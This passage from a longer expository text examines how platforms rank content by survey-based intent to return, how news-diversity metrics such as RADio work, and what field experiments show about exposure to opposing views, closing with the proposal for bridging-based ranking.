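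A gain of five percentage points from one answer about one video is surprisingly large. This may be partly because the question comes close to asking about the outcome itself. Someone who opens the app every day can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video. The baseline accounts for past habits, but users know things about their plans that the logs don't contain. For example, someone who is about to delete the app will answer "very unlikely" even after a good video. The answer can therefore improve a forecast without measuring how much the video contributed to the person's return.

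### Turning intent to return into a ranking score

To use the measure in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues needed predictions for people who had never seen the survey. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative. They left out neutral answers, which had made the model worse at telling the other two groups apart. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of a positive answer:

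p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is a list of features, including the main ranker's behavioural predictions, w holds the weight of each feature, and b is a constant. The formula turns any weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The platform then adjusts its existing score for each video:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p).
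- If p is anywhere in between, the score stays the same.

The researchers don't publish α or β. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, five videos that all start with a score of 0.50 would end up as follows.

| Predicted intent to return (p) | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.77 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.36 |

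Every video with a prediction above 0.76 gets the same boost, whether the prediction is 0.77 or 0.95, and a video just below 0.76 gets none. Demotion starts below 0.38 and increases gradually as the prediction falls. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that about 80 per cent of boosted videos would deserve the boost according to the survey. For demotions they accepted 60 per cent, so up to four in ten demoted videos might have received a positive answer. A video demoted by mistake loses almost nothing if its prediction is just below 0.38.

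They tested the new scores on live users for 14 days:

| Outcome | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

Even the ICWSM version describes these figures both as percentage changes and as percentage points. Sessions per user is a count, so only a percentage change makes sense for it. A percentage change is also the more plausible reading for reported content, because a fall of 1.36 percentage points would mean users had been reporting more than 1 per cent of content.

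If so, the effect on retention is tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would make about one extra visit a year. A platform with a billion visits a day would gain 300,000 a day, so a company might still care. The margin of error only just excludes zero. The paper also lists only the outcomes that changed significantly, so readers can't see how many others were checked.

The reductions in complaints are larger and, for reported content, much more certain. The feed seems to have shown people fewer videos they actively disliked. Demotion may account for much of this, but the researchers didn't test it separately from the boost.

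The preprint presented the measure as capturing long-term user intentions. In the ICWSM version, the researchers acknowledged that next-day predictions and a two-week test can't establish longer-term value to users.

### Does a worthwhile video bring people back?

Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to reflective preference, because it asks people to judge how they spent their time. It did not improve the forecast, which seems to weaken the case that ranking by considered judgement will also help a company retain users.

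The result doesn't rule that out, because a question can fail to improve a forecast and still be useful for ranking, as Meta's experience with UTIS shows. Interest matching did not significantly improve the next-day predictions, yet Meta reports that ranking with it improved retention. At Kuaishou, ranking with the satisfaction question raised a seven-day retention measure by about 0.04 per cent. A person's answer improves a forecast only if it adds information about them that the logs lack. A ranking test measures the effect of changing thousands of recommendations, and those changes may add up even if a single video hardly matters.

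The time frame could also matter, because people might take months to stop using a feed that wastes their time. At the industry workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models tracked long-term retention. Others did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the company defined retention.

Bakhshi and colleagues tested only the intent-to-return score on live users. Meta could easily compare it with a "worth your time" score built in the same way. It could use each score to rank videos for a random group of users for six months, then compare the groups' retention and how they feel about their use of the app.

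Even if "worth your time" did worse in that comparison on retention, it might still be the better measure of what people endorse. A video that persuades someone to go for a walk could be worth their time yet make them less likely to return for similar videos. Ranking by intent to return could demote that video and promote videos that people come back for only out of habit.

### YouTube, Pinterest and Instagram

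YouTube has used viewer surveys for about a decade. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly from surveys. An early report in Arab News described a model that used a large, ongoing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. The engineers wanted to avoid the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube still lists satisfaction surveys among its recommendation signals, along with dislikes and "not interested" feedback. It doesn't publish how much weight it gives the answers, so outsiders can't tell how different the recommendations would be without them.

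In March 2026, YouTube also began asking viewers whether videos were "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*. The answers help YouTube detect such videos, whereas its satisfaction surveys concern the individual viewer's experience.

Pinterest, where people save images and links to collections, judges value by what they do after the first click. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a prediction of whether a user will save an item and later return to it. The value formula gives this prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save. In a two-month test in 2025 on Pinterest's page of related items, with about 12 million users in each group, the change raised the number of active users by 0.1 per cent and total time spent by 0.39 per cent. Pinterest then adopted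 it.

Going back to a recipe days after saving it suggests more deliberate interest than tapping on it once. But most of the revisits Pinterest counts are views on the same day, and some may just be users scrolling past the item in their own collection. The measure also favours certain subjects. Jiang and colleagues found that beauty and architecture gained saves, while finance and health lost them. Users save health items fairly often but revisit them less. Someone who reads health advice once and follows it benefits without making the revisit that Pinterest rewards.

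Instagram's "Your Algorithm" tool shows users a list of interests inferred from their activity, which they can edit to see more or less of a topic. Instagram tested the tool on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed that June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). The tool's effect will depend on how many people edit the list and how much weight their choices get relative to their clicks, but Instagram has not yet published either figure.

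## Measuring diversity in news recommenders

A reader could rate every article in a feed highly and still see only one side of a dispute. Many newspapers and public broadcasters see it as part of their job to show people a range of subjects and views. To build a recommender that does this, they first have to decide which kind of range they mean.

Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed twelve people involved with recommenders at a public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library in the Netherlands for *Diversity of What?* (2024). They asked each person to think aloud while picking a diverse set of five items from fifteen. The participants' ideas of diversity varied widely, even though all three organisations had a public-service mission. The researchers consider a standard definition unlikely and want each organisation to explain what diversity means in its own system. They warn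 that the definition may otherwise come to depend on whatever data is easiest to count.

### Variety within a list

A common technical measure is *intra-list distance*, the average dissimilarity between all pairs of articles in a list:

intra-list distance = Σ d(i, j) / number of pairs

Here d(i, j) is 0 if two articles are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Developers often calculate it from the words the articles share.

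*Calibration* instead compares the list with what the user has read before. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, adopt this formula from earlier research:

calibration = Σ r(c) × log₂[r(c) / q(c)]

For each category c, r(c) is its share of the user's past reading and q(c) is its share of the recommended list. A score of 0 means the shares match exactly, and higher scores mean a worse match.

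Suppose 60 per cent of a reader's past articles were about politics, 20 per cent about sport and 20 per cent about culture. Two recommenders each offer five articles. For simplicity, d is 0 for a pair of articles on the same topic and 1 for any other pair.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | Tax cut: the government's case | Tax cut: the government's case |
| Article 2 | Tax cut: the opposition's case | Football |
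| Article 3 | Tax cut: who would gain | Theatre |
| Article 4 | Football | Astronomy |
| Article 5 | Theatre | Travel |
| **Intra-list distance** | **0.7** | **1.0** |
| **Calibration** | **0** | **0.95** |

List B has the highest possible intra-list distance, while List A's is lower because three of its ten pairs share a topic. But List A fits the reader's interests exactly, and List B fits them badly. Only List A has both sides of the tax argument, and neither measure reflects this difference.

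Calibration can stop a reader's main interest from crowding out smaller ones, but it does not widen their interests. A list of five football articles gets a perfect calibration score for someone who has only ever read about football.

Developers can also build variety into the ranking itself. One standard method, *maximal marginal relevance*, fills the list one article at a time and gives each remaining candidate a new score at every step:

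score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest article already chosen

Suppose the list already contains one article about the tax cut. A second tax article has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, and a football report has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. If λ is 0.9, the tax article scores 0.73 and the football report scores 0.53. If λ is 0.5, the tax article scores 0.05 and the football report scores 0.25. The scores are equal when λ is 0.7, so the developer's choice of λ determines which article the reader sees. If similarity depends on shared words, the second tax article gets about the same penalty whether it repeats the first one's argument or rebuts it.

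### Four models of democracy

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, starts from what news is supposed to do for a democracy. She describes liberal, participatory and deliberative recommenders, and touches on critical theories of democracy. Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues later developed the critical version as a fourth model and proposed ways to measure all four.

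| Model | What citizens need from news | Suitable recommendations | Share given to each viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Freedom to choose for themselves | Topics and style that suit the individual | No set share |
| Participatory | Knowledge to take an active part in politics | Shared topics, at a level that suits the reader | In proportion to its prevalence |
| Deliberative | Exposure to arguments they can weigh | Shared topics in a calm, rational tone | Equal |
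| Critical | Awareness of injustice and excluded groups | Marginalised voices, often in an emotional tone | More for less common views |

In the liberal model, a feed of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if the person has freely chosen it. Helberger sees a use for some filter bubbles, since they could help experts learn more about their subject. A participatory recommender might nudge the same person towards political news. A deliberative one could use personal data to find arguments the reader hasn't seen, which is the opposite of how most feeds use it.

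Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues turn these ideas into five measures. The first, *calibration*, is extended to cover how difficult articles are as well as their topics. *Fragmentation* is how much the news stories shown to different users differ. *Activation* is the emotional strength of the articles, *representation* is the balance of viewpoints, and *alternative voices* is the presence of people from minority groups.

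The models conflict on some of these measures, so a change that improves a feed under one model can make it worse under another. A liberal recommender can have high fragmentation because people follow their own interests, whereas participatory and deliberative recommenders need low fragmentation so that people know about the same events.

### How RADio scores a list

The first versions of the measures used different scales, and most ignored the order of the articles. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) puts all the measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to articles near the top of the ranking.

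To score a list, software first labels each article, for example by the political parties it mentions. The article's weight is 1 divided by its rank, so the first counts five times as much as the fifth. The share of each label x in the list is then:

Q(x) = total weight of the articles with label x / total weight of all articles

RADio compares these shares with a target distribution, P. Its preferred measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

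D(P, Q) = √[H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)]

M is the average of P and Q. H is *entropy*, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. For P, it is −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). D is 0 when the list matches the target and 1 when they do not overlap.

A hypothetical newsroom has published many articles about the tax cut, of which 80 per cent give the government's view and 20 per cent the opposition's. A recommender picks three articles that give the government's view and two that give the opposition's. The scores below show how far this list is from each model's target.

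| Order of the five articles | Weighted opposition share | Participatory target (20%) | Deliberative target (50%) | Critical target (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government articles first | 20% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Opposition articles first | 66% | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The same five articles match the participatory target almost perfectly in one order but miss it by a wide margin in the other. Without rank weights, the opposition's share would be 40 per cent in both orders.

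Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues tested RADio on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of clicks by a million MSN News users in October and November 2019. They compared four neural recommenders with a ranking by popularity and a random order. They added intra-list distance in an extended version of the paper (2024). Accuracy in the table is NDCG, which measures how close to the top a recommender puts the articles that people clicked.

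| | Neural recommenders | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.41–0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Intra-list distance | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 | – |
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The neural recommenders stayed closer to people's past interests, as one would expect of systems trained on clicks. Their intra-list distance was almost at the maximum because most news articles share few words. By that measure they looked extremely diverse, but on representation they matched the available mix of political actors about as closely as the popularity ranking did.

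The 2022 paper suggested that the neural recommenders would suit a participatory broadcaster because of their low fragmentation. But their score of 0.88 is close to the maximum of 1, and ranking by popularity did just as well. The extended version omits this example. Ranking by popularity would normally show everyone the same stories. Its fragmentation was probably so high here because the recommenders could only reorder the articles that MSN had already selected for each user.

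The random order's result is also puzzling, because it diverged most from the available articles when a random choice should resemble them on average. Short random lists do differ from the average by chance, but the neural lists were just as short. A critical recommender needs high divergence on representation and alternative voices, so by these scores the random order suited it best. The researchers don't accept that conclusion. The score measures only how far a list is from the available articles, so a list with unusually few minority voices could score as high as one with unusually many.

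More recent systems use such measures to choose articles as well as to audit them. The recommender in *D-RDW* (2025) lets developers set a target distribution, and it scored best on almost all RADio measures in a test on the news dataset EB-NeRD. But the comparison included AUC scores below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, so it is weak evidence of whether people would want to read the articles. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies RADio to the earlier step of selecting candidates, which could help with the narrow shortlists that limited the MIND test.

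### What news organisations have tried

Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues describe earlier interviews at nine European public-service media organisations, where staff considered diversity essential but were reluctant to let an algorithm take over from editors. According to the extended RADio paper, BBC staff have written that they need suitable measures for the values in their editorial guidelines.

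*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test at the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*. Editors there place the first four articles on the front page and decide which others are eligible. An algorithm then ranks most of the page by popularity, recency and past click rates. From November 2023 to January 2024, the newspaper randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers either to this ranking or to one in which a prediction of the reader's own interests made up 20 per cent of the score.

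| | Existing ranking | With 20% personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Articles seen per user | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per user | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Clicks per article seen | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Time on each clicked article | 103 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Share of each clicked article read | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Concentration of articles seen (Gini) | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Concentration of clicks (Gini) | 0.552 | 0.542 |

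The click rate rose by about 15 per cent, mostly because people scrolled past fewer articles. They clicked on only 1 per cent more articles. Readers still benefited, because they found slightly more to read with less searching, and *Aftenposten* adopted the new ranking.

The Gini index is 0 when every section of the newspaper gets the same attention and close to 1 when a single section gets nearly all of it. Both Gini figures fell, so attention spread a little more evenly across the sections, which Holzleitner and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. However, they measured attention across each group of readers as a whole. If sports fans saw more sport and theatre lovers more theatre, the total could become more even while each person's reading became narrower. The test also compared personalisation with a ranking based largely on popularity, so it doesn't show what would happen if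 a newspaper ranked for diversity.

Holzleitner and colleagues also review earlier tests, two of which come closer to ranking by an editorial value. In 2019, a Dutch financial newspaper gave more weight to recent articles for ten days, in a test with about 1,100 readers. The recommendations became more varied, and their accuracy did not change significantly, but a test with so few readers could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. In a much larger test, a Japanese news app recommended only articles that met a quality standard, and clicks and advertising sales increased. None of the tests in the review ranked articles by viewpoint.

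A change to search may also spread attention. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment with generative AI search for news. Among people who consumed at least two articles or AI answers, the top ten's share of consumption was 36.7 per cent with the AI search and 40.7 per cent without it. The researchers selected these people by what they read after the experiment began, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

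### The Spotify experiment

A field experiment at Spotify measured variety for individuals and for the whole group, and the two moved in opposite directions. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) covers 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try". Half saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. The other half saw podcasts chosen by a model that predicted each person's taste, mainly from the music they listened to.

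Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29 per cent, from about 77 to 99 per thousand users. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each listener's podcasts using entropy with the natural logarithm. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their listening equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 per cent lower with personalisation. Differences between listeners grew by 6 per cent.

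Personalisation attracted people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast, so the 11.5 per cent figure isn't a clean causal effect. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way. The entropy of these people's listening fell by 0.07, which supports the finding that personalisation narrowed listening. They also played slightly fewer podcasts, so all of the growth in streams came from new listeners. Playing fewer podcasts leaves less room for variety, which could account for some of the narrowing.

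Spotify would have had to give up a large increase in listening to keep the more varied popular list, but the experiment doesn't show how much listening a recommender must generally give up for diversity. Both lists were meant to increase podcast listening, and neither ranking included a term for variety. A personalised list with a small penalty for similar podcasts might have kept most of the new listeners.

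There may also be a commercial reason to want variety. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier study of Spotify in which people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become subscribers. If diversity caused this, a narrower feed could hurt retention even as streams increase. But the correlation may instead arise because people who already love the service explore more of it.

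### Labels, targets and readers

A diversity score is reliable only if the articles are labelled accurately. In the MIND test, RADio counted a person as a "minority voice" if the software couldn't match their name to a Wikipedia page. That rule would include a little-known accountant from the majority population and exclude a famous politician from a minority. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues call this heavily oversimplified, and they had no correct labels to check their software against. The divergence formula also treats two left-wing parties as no more alike than a far-left and a far-right one.

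The researchers propose asking editors to check the labels. Newer language models should do better than the simple tools used in 2022. In the Twitter audit, GPT-4's labels produced the same overall pattern as readers' own labels. But better software can't determine who belongs to a minority, and Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues warn that automated gender classification systematically mislabels transgender people. They want the operators of any recommender that promotes certain voices to disclose its criteria and let outsiders audit them.

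Even with accurate labels, choosing a diversity target is a political decision. Equal space for every view helps small parties, while proportional space helps large ones. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) objects that the debate relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignores *agonism*, which treats lasting conflict as a normal part of democracy. RADio's designers reply that no model of democracy is inherently better and that each media organisation should choose one that fits its mission. They also point out that most current recommenders already follow the liberal model, although nobody intended this.

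This reply works well for a newspaper, which has always had an editorial line and whose readers can buy another paper, but less well for a platform that supplies much of a country's news. The "proportional" target also has a technical problem, because RADio's tests compare recommendations with the articles available. If a newsroom gives a party too little coverage, a list with the same shortfall gets a perfect score. An organisation that wants to reflect society would need a target from outside its own archive, such as election results.

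Readers may also ignore the articles that a diverse ranking adds. In a news-selection experiment, *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) found that articles at the top of a list received 17.8 per cent of clicks and those at the bottom 7.8 per cent. A recommender can therefore draw some attention to an unfamiliar view by placing it higher. But the number of likes shown beside an article made a bigger difference. Articles with the most likes received 21 per cent of clicks and those with the fewest 7.2 per cent. An article from outside a reader's usual sources could lose much of the benefit of a high position if it is shown with few likes.

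A news site could test this by adding a viewpoint target to its ranking for a random group of subscribers and hiding the like counts for half of them. It would need to track each person's choices, as Spotify did, because totals for the whole audience can hide the fact that individuals are reading more narrowly. It would also need to survey the subscribers to find out whether the added articles changed their attitudes.

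## Experiments that changed how diverse people's sources were

People who favour ranking for diverse viewpoints usually hope that seeing the other side will make users better informed or less hostile. Researchers have tested this by changing what people saw on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. One experiment pushed some people further towards their own side and another made people slightly warmer towards the other party. In two more, researchers detected no change in attitudes.

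### Paying people to follow the other side

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot, or automated account, for a month, without saying what it would post. Each day, the bot retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing political side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by taking weekly quizzes on the tweets.

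Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views than Republicans who didn't, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. The difference between the parties is only borderline significant on the published figures, so the results are weak evidence that Republicans react worse than Democrats.

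The estimated effect was larger for people who paid more attention, reaching 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. This does not prove that reading more tweets made people more conservative, because the method of calculation largely produces the pattern. The method attributes the whole effect of the offer to the people who met a given standard of attention. With a stricter standard, fewer people account for the same total, so the effect per person goes up. The 0.60 figure also comes from only 53 people, so the figure of 0.12 is safer.

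Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. The bot exposed people to opposing views, but it also showed them more political content overall, nearly all of it from prominent political figures and organisations.

### Offering a free subscription

For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy recruited about 37,500 American Facebook users through advertisements in early 2018. He offered a random third of them subscriptions to four liberal news outlets, including MSNBC, and another third subscriptions to four conservative ones, including Fox News. The rest got no offer. Participants could choose whether to subscribe, which they did by clicking the usual "like" button, and he didn't pay them for it.

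In Levy's 2019 working paper, 45 per cent of people offered outlets that leaned towards the other side subscribed to at least one, compared with 56 per cent of people offered outlets that matched their own views. About 17,600 people answered a second survey two months later. An index of affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones.

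That figure compares the two offers with each other, not with an unchanged feed. Levy did this because people who received no offer were more likely to complete the second survey, which could have biased a comparison with them. A separate comparison with that group suggests that most of the difference came from the opposing outlets.

The feeling-thermometer gap between the two parties shrank by 0.58 degrees, or by about 1 degree among those who subscribed. For comparison, the gap had widened by 3.83 degrees in the United States between 1996 and 2016. Policy opinions did not change. Levy suggests that people came to see the reasoning behind the other party's positions without being persuaded by it. Consistent with this, the clearest change was that they found it easier to see things from the other party's point of view.

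The change to their feeds was small. Among people who let Levy record their browsing, offering opposing outlets added about 31 posts in two weeks to a typical feed of around 2,200, while offering like-minded outlets added 67. Some of the difference arose because people accepted fewer opposing outlets, but the largest part came from Facebook's algorithm, which showed fewer posts from an opposing outlet even after someone had subscribed to it.

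Levy estimates that a feed with equal amounts of news from both sides would narrow the thermometer gap by nearly 4 degrees, reversing about twenty years of growth. This estimate is much less certain than the experimental result because it assumes that the effect would keep growing in proportion as the share of opposing news rose from 17 to 50 per cent. It also ignores the possibility that people would leave for another platform, though people offered opposing outlets in the experiment seemed to use Facebook a little less.

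### Turning down like-minded sources

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a much bigger change to people's feeds. The academics worked with Meta, which could not block publication. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook demoted posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups for about half of 23,377 volunteers. It judged a page's political leaning by its audience, so a gardening page with mostly conservative followers counted as conservative.

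| Source of the posts people saw | Usual ranking | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Well over half of the freed space went to politically neutral sources. People choose most of the accounts in their feed, and few of those accounts lean the other way politically, so a ranking algorithm has few opposing posts to promote. The new feed also contained slightly less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

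None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably. They included affective polarization, policy positions and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the eight. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge. None of the 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

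People didn't spend significantly less time on Facebook, but they partly compensated for the change. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than people with the usual feed were, and when they saw an opposing post, they were less likely to.

### Steering YouTube towards news

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that altered people's viewing histories, because the researchers had no access to YouTube's ranking. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in the United States, who installed a browser extension for a month. For one group, the extension spent two weeks playing videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab. YouTube treated these videos as part of the person's viewing history and recommended more news. Another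 group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section.

The banner had no observable effect, but the hidden videos raised news by 12 percentage points as a share of recommendations and by 16 points as a share of viewing, as summarised in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026). That came to about one extra news video per day of YouTube use. People's political viewing also became more balanced, especially among conservatives, and some of this lasted after the extension stopped. They didn't use YouTube any less.

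These results suggest that many people see little news on YouTube because the algorithm rarely offers it, not because they refuse to watch it. But watching more news had no detectable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, affective polarization or support for democratic norms.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect on attitudes. If participants were split evenly between the two treatments and a control group, each group had about 700 people. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect an effect only if it is at least about 0.15 standard deviations, five times the size of the one Levy found. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer test, found that adding news to people's feeds did reduce polarization.

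Li, Wertz and colleagues also tried to reproduce the YouTube result with 13,835 users simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini. When two news posts replaced other posts in a 40-post feed, the share of likes, comments and other actions that involved news rose from 1.1 to 7.6 per cent. When the same two posts were near the top, the share reached 40.8 per cent. The first result is in the same direction as the human data, but the second looks exaggerated, because in the news-selection experiment described earlier, articles at the top of a list got little more than twice as many clicks as those at the bottom. The simulation measured only engagement, not whether people's attitudes would change.

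### Why the results differ

| | What people saw more of | How they came to see it | Amount | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Tweets by opposing politicians, commentators and organisations | Payment | 24 tweets a day for a month | Republicans' policy views 0.11 SD more conservative |
| Levy | Posts by opposing news outlets | Free choice after an offer | About 31 posts in the first two weeks | Affective polarization 0.03 SD lower |
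| Nyhan and colleagues | All kinds of posts from neutral and opposing sources | Changed ranking | About 16 more opposing posts a day for three months | None detected |
| Yu and colleagues | Balanced news videos | Changed recommendations | About one video a day for two weeks | None detected |

The type of content probably explains part of the difference. Politicians' tweets often attack the reader's party, whereas even partisan news outlets also report events. Levy gives this as one reason his result differs from Bail and colleagues'. The Facebook election experiment mostly added non-political material. Only about 7 per cent of what a typical American user saw on Facebook was political. If the same share of the 16 extra opposing posts was political, people saw about one more political post a day from the other side.

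Levy's other reason is that people in his experiment could stop whenever they liked. Someone who found Fox News infuriating could decline the offer, scroll past the posts or unsubscribe, while the Twitter users had a financial reason to keep reading. A platform that forced opposing posts into everyone's feed would reach people who would never have subscribed, so the effects may be worse than Levy's result suggests. The Twitter result may be a poor guide too, because ordinary users can ignore posts they dislike.

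The amount of exposure matters, but it can't explain the results alone. Levy's participants had the smallest change to their feeds but were the only ones whose attitudes improved. However, his study was also large enough to detect a tiny effect. The Facebook election experiment was about as large, and its researchers calculated that it could detect even smaller changes in affective polarization than Levy found. But their more cautious test ruled out only effects several times larger. The two results, "a fall" and "no effect", are therefore closer than they sound.

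The experiments also measured different things. Bail and colleagues reported changes in policy views, while Levy found that feelings about the parties improved. These findings are compatible, because a person can become more attached to their own policies while disliking the other party less. The studies still conflict on policy views, because Levy looked for a backlash among people who received opposing news and found none.

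Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, come closest to testing viewpoint diversity as a ranking rule. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, and a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't.

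The slanted system raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by about 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Their opinions hardly moved, as most of the differences were not significant and the largest significant change was 0.05 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. Yet among people with moderate views, the side taken by the first video did affect opinions. So an assigned video can persuade people, while a moderate change in the mix of videos on offer makes little difference to what they think. The sessions lasted only about 23 minutes on average, so years of slanted recommendations might still have an effect.

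### What authors would do

None of these experiments was large enough to give authors a reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a full rollout to reduce polarization more, partly because authors would respond to it.

With source diversity, though, authors' responses could help or hurt. Suppose a platform takes a fifth of the political posts each person sees from the other side and chooses them by predicted engagement. Partisan authors would gain a new audience, and the posts that most provoked that audience could do best. If the platform instead favoured pages with politically mixed followers, publishers might try to appeal to both sides or avoid politics.

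A platform could test how ranking affects what local politicians and news outlets post, and what their readers think, by changing the ranking for most users in some regions and leaving it alone in others. The test would have to run long enough to compare both. It would still miss part of the effect, because national figures would continue to write for the whole country.

### What to expect from diverse sources alone

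Changing the mix of sources reliably changes what people read and watch, and in the Facebook and YouTube tests it did not clearly reduce time on the platform. The evidence that it changes what people think is much weaker. A few weeks or months of more varied sources left most attitudes unchanged, and the one improvement was about half a degree on a 100-degree scale.

The evidence on knowledge is also discouraging. Levy found no strong effect on people's answers to questions about the news, and the extra news on YouTube didn't make people's beliefs more accurate. People can get the same facts from television or friends, so one more source may add little.

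A news organisation may still want diverse recommendations because it owes each party a fair hearing or wants readers to have the choice. Those aims don't depend on changing anyone's mind. But choosing posts by the side they come from is too crude a way to reduce hostility, because a rule that only counts sources treats a fair-minded report and an insult from the same opposing source the same.

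## The proposal to rank by approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking ranks a post by how people on opposing sides respond to it, regardless of which side it comes from. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, proposed rewarding posts that lead to positive interactions between people who usually disagree, including on divisive subjects. He imagines two articles about immigration. An engagement-based feed would favour whichever one kept people on the app, probably the one that leaves them ranting, while a bridging feed would favour the one that helps each side understand the other.

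Ovadya's main concern is what people choose to write. Attention brings money, status and power, so politicians and journalists adapt to whatever a feed rewards. He is therefore unconvinced by two popular remedies. A chronological feed rewards the people who post most. Letting users pick their own algorithm gives readers more control, but he doubts it would change authors' incentives much.

### What bridging is meant to achieve

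In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Luke Thorburn hope that greater understanding and trust across divides will make room for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". They call a system bridging to the extent that how it directs attention contributes to this goal. By that definition, a feed full of posts that both sides like isn't bridging if it leaves trust unchanged.

Bridging would succeed if people who disagree about abortion, for example, argued about it with less contempt. They could all welcome a fair account of the debate and still vote in opposite ways, and Ovadya and Thorburn don't want to move everyone to the political centre. Nor do they want to remove divisive posts. Ranking changes how much attention a post gets but leaves it online, although Ovadya expects that platforms would have less hateful material to remove if such material no longer attracted attention.

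Ovadya and Thorburn also claim that every system involving human attention, from a feed to a search engine to a public meeting, rewards or punishes bridging to some extent. This almost follows from their definition, since any system that affects trust between groups must either raise or lower it. The claim implies that a company can't stay neutral by keeping its current ranking. It doesn't show that today's feeds lower trust, and Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that researchers still dispute how far digital media caused the rise in affective polarization.

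### Three kinds of signal

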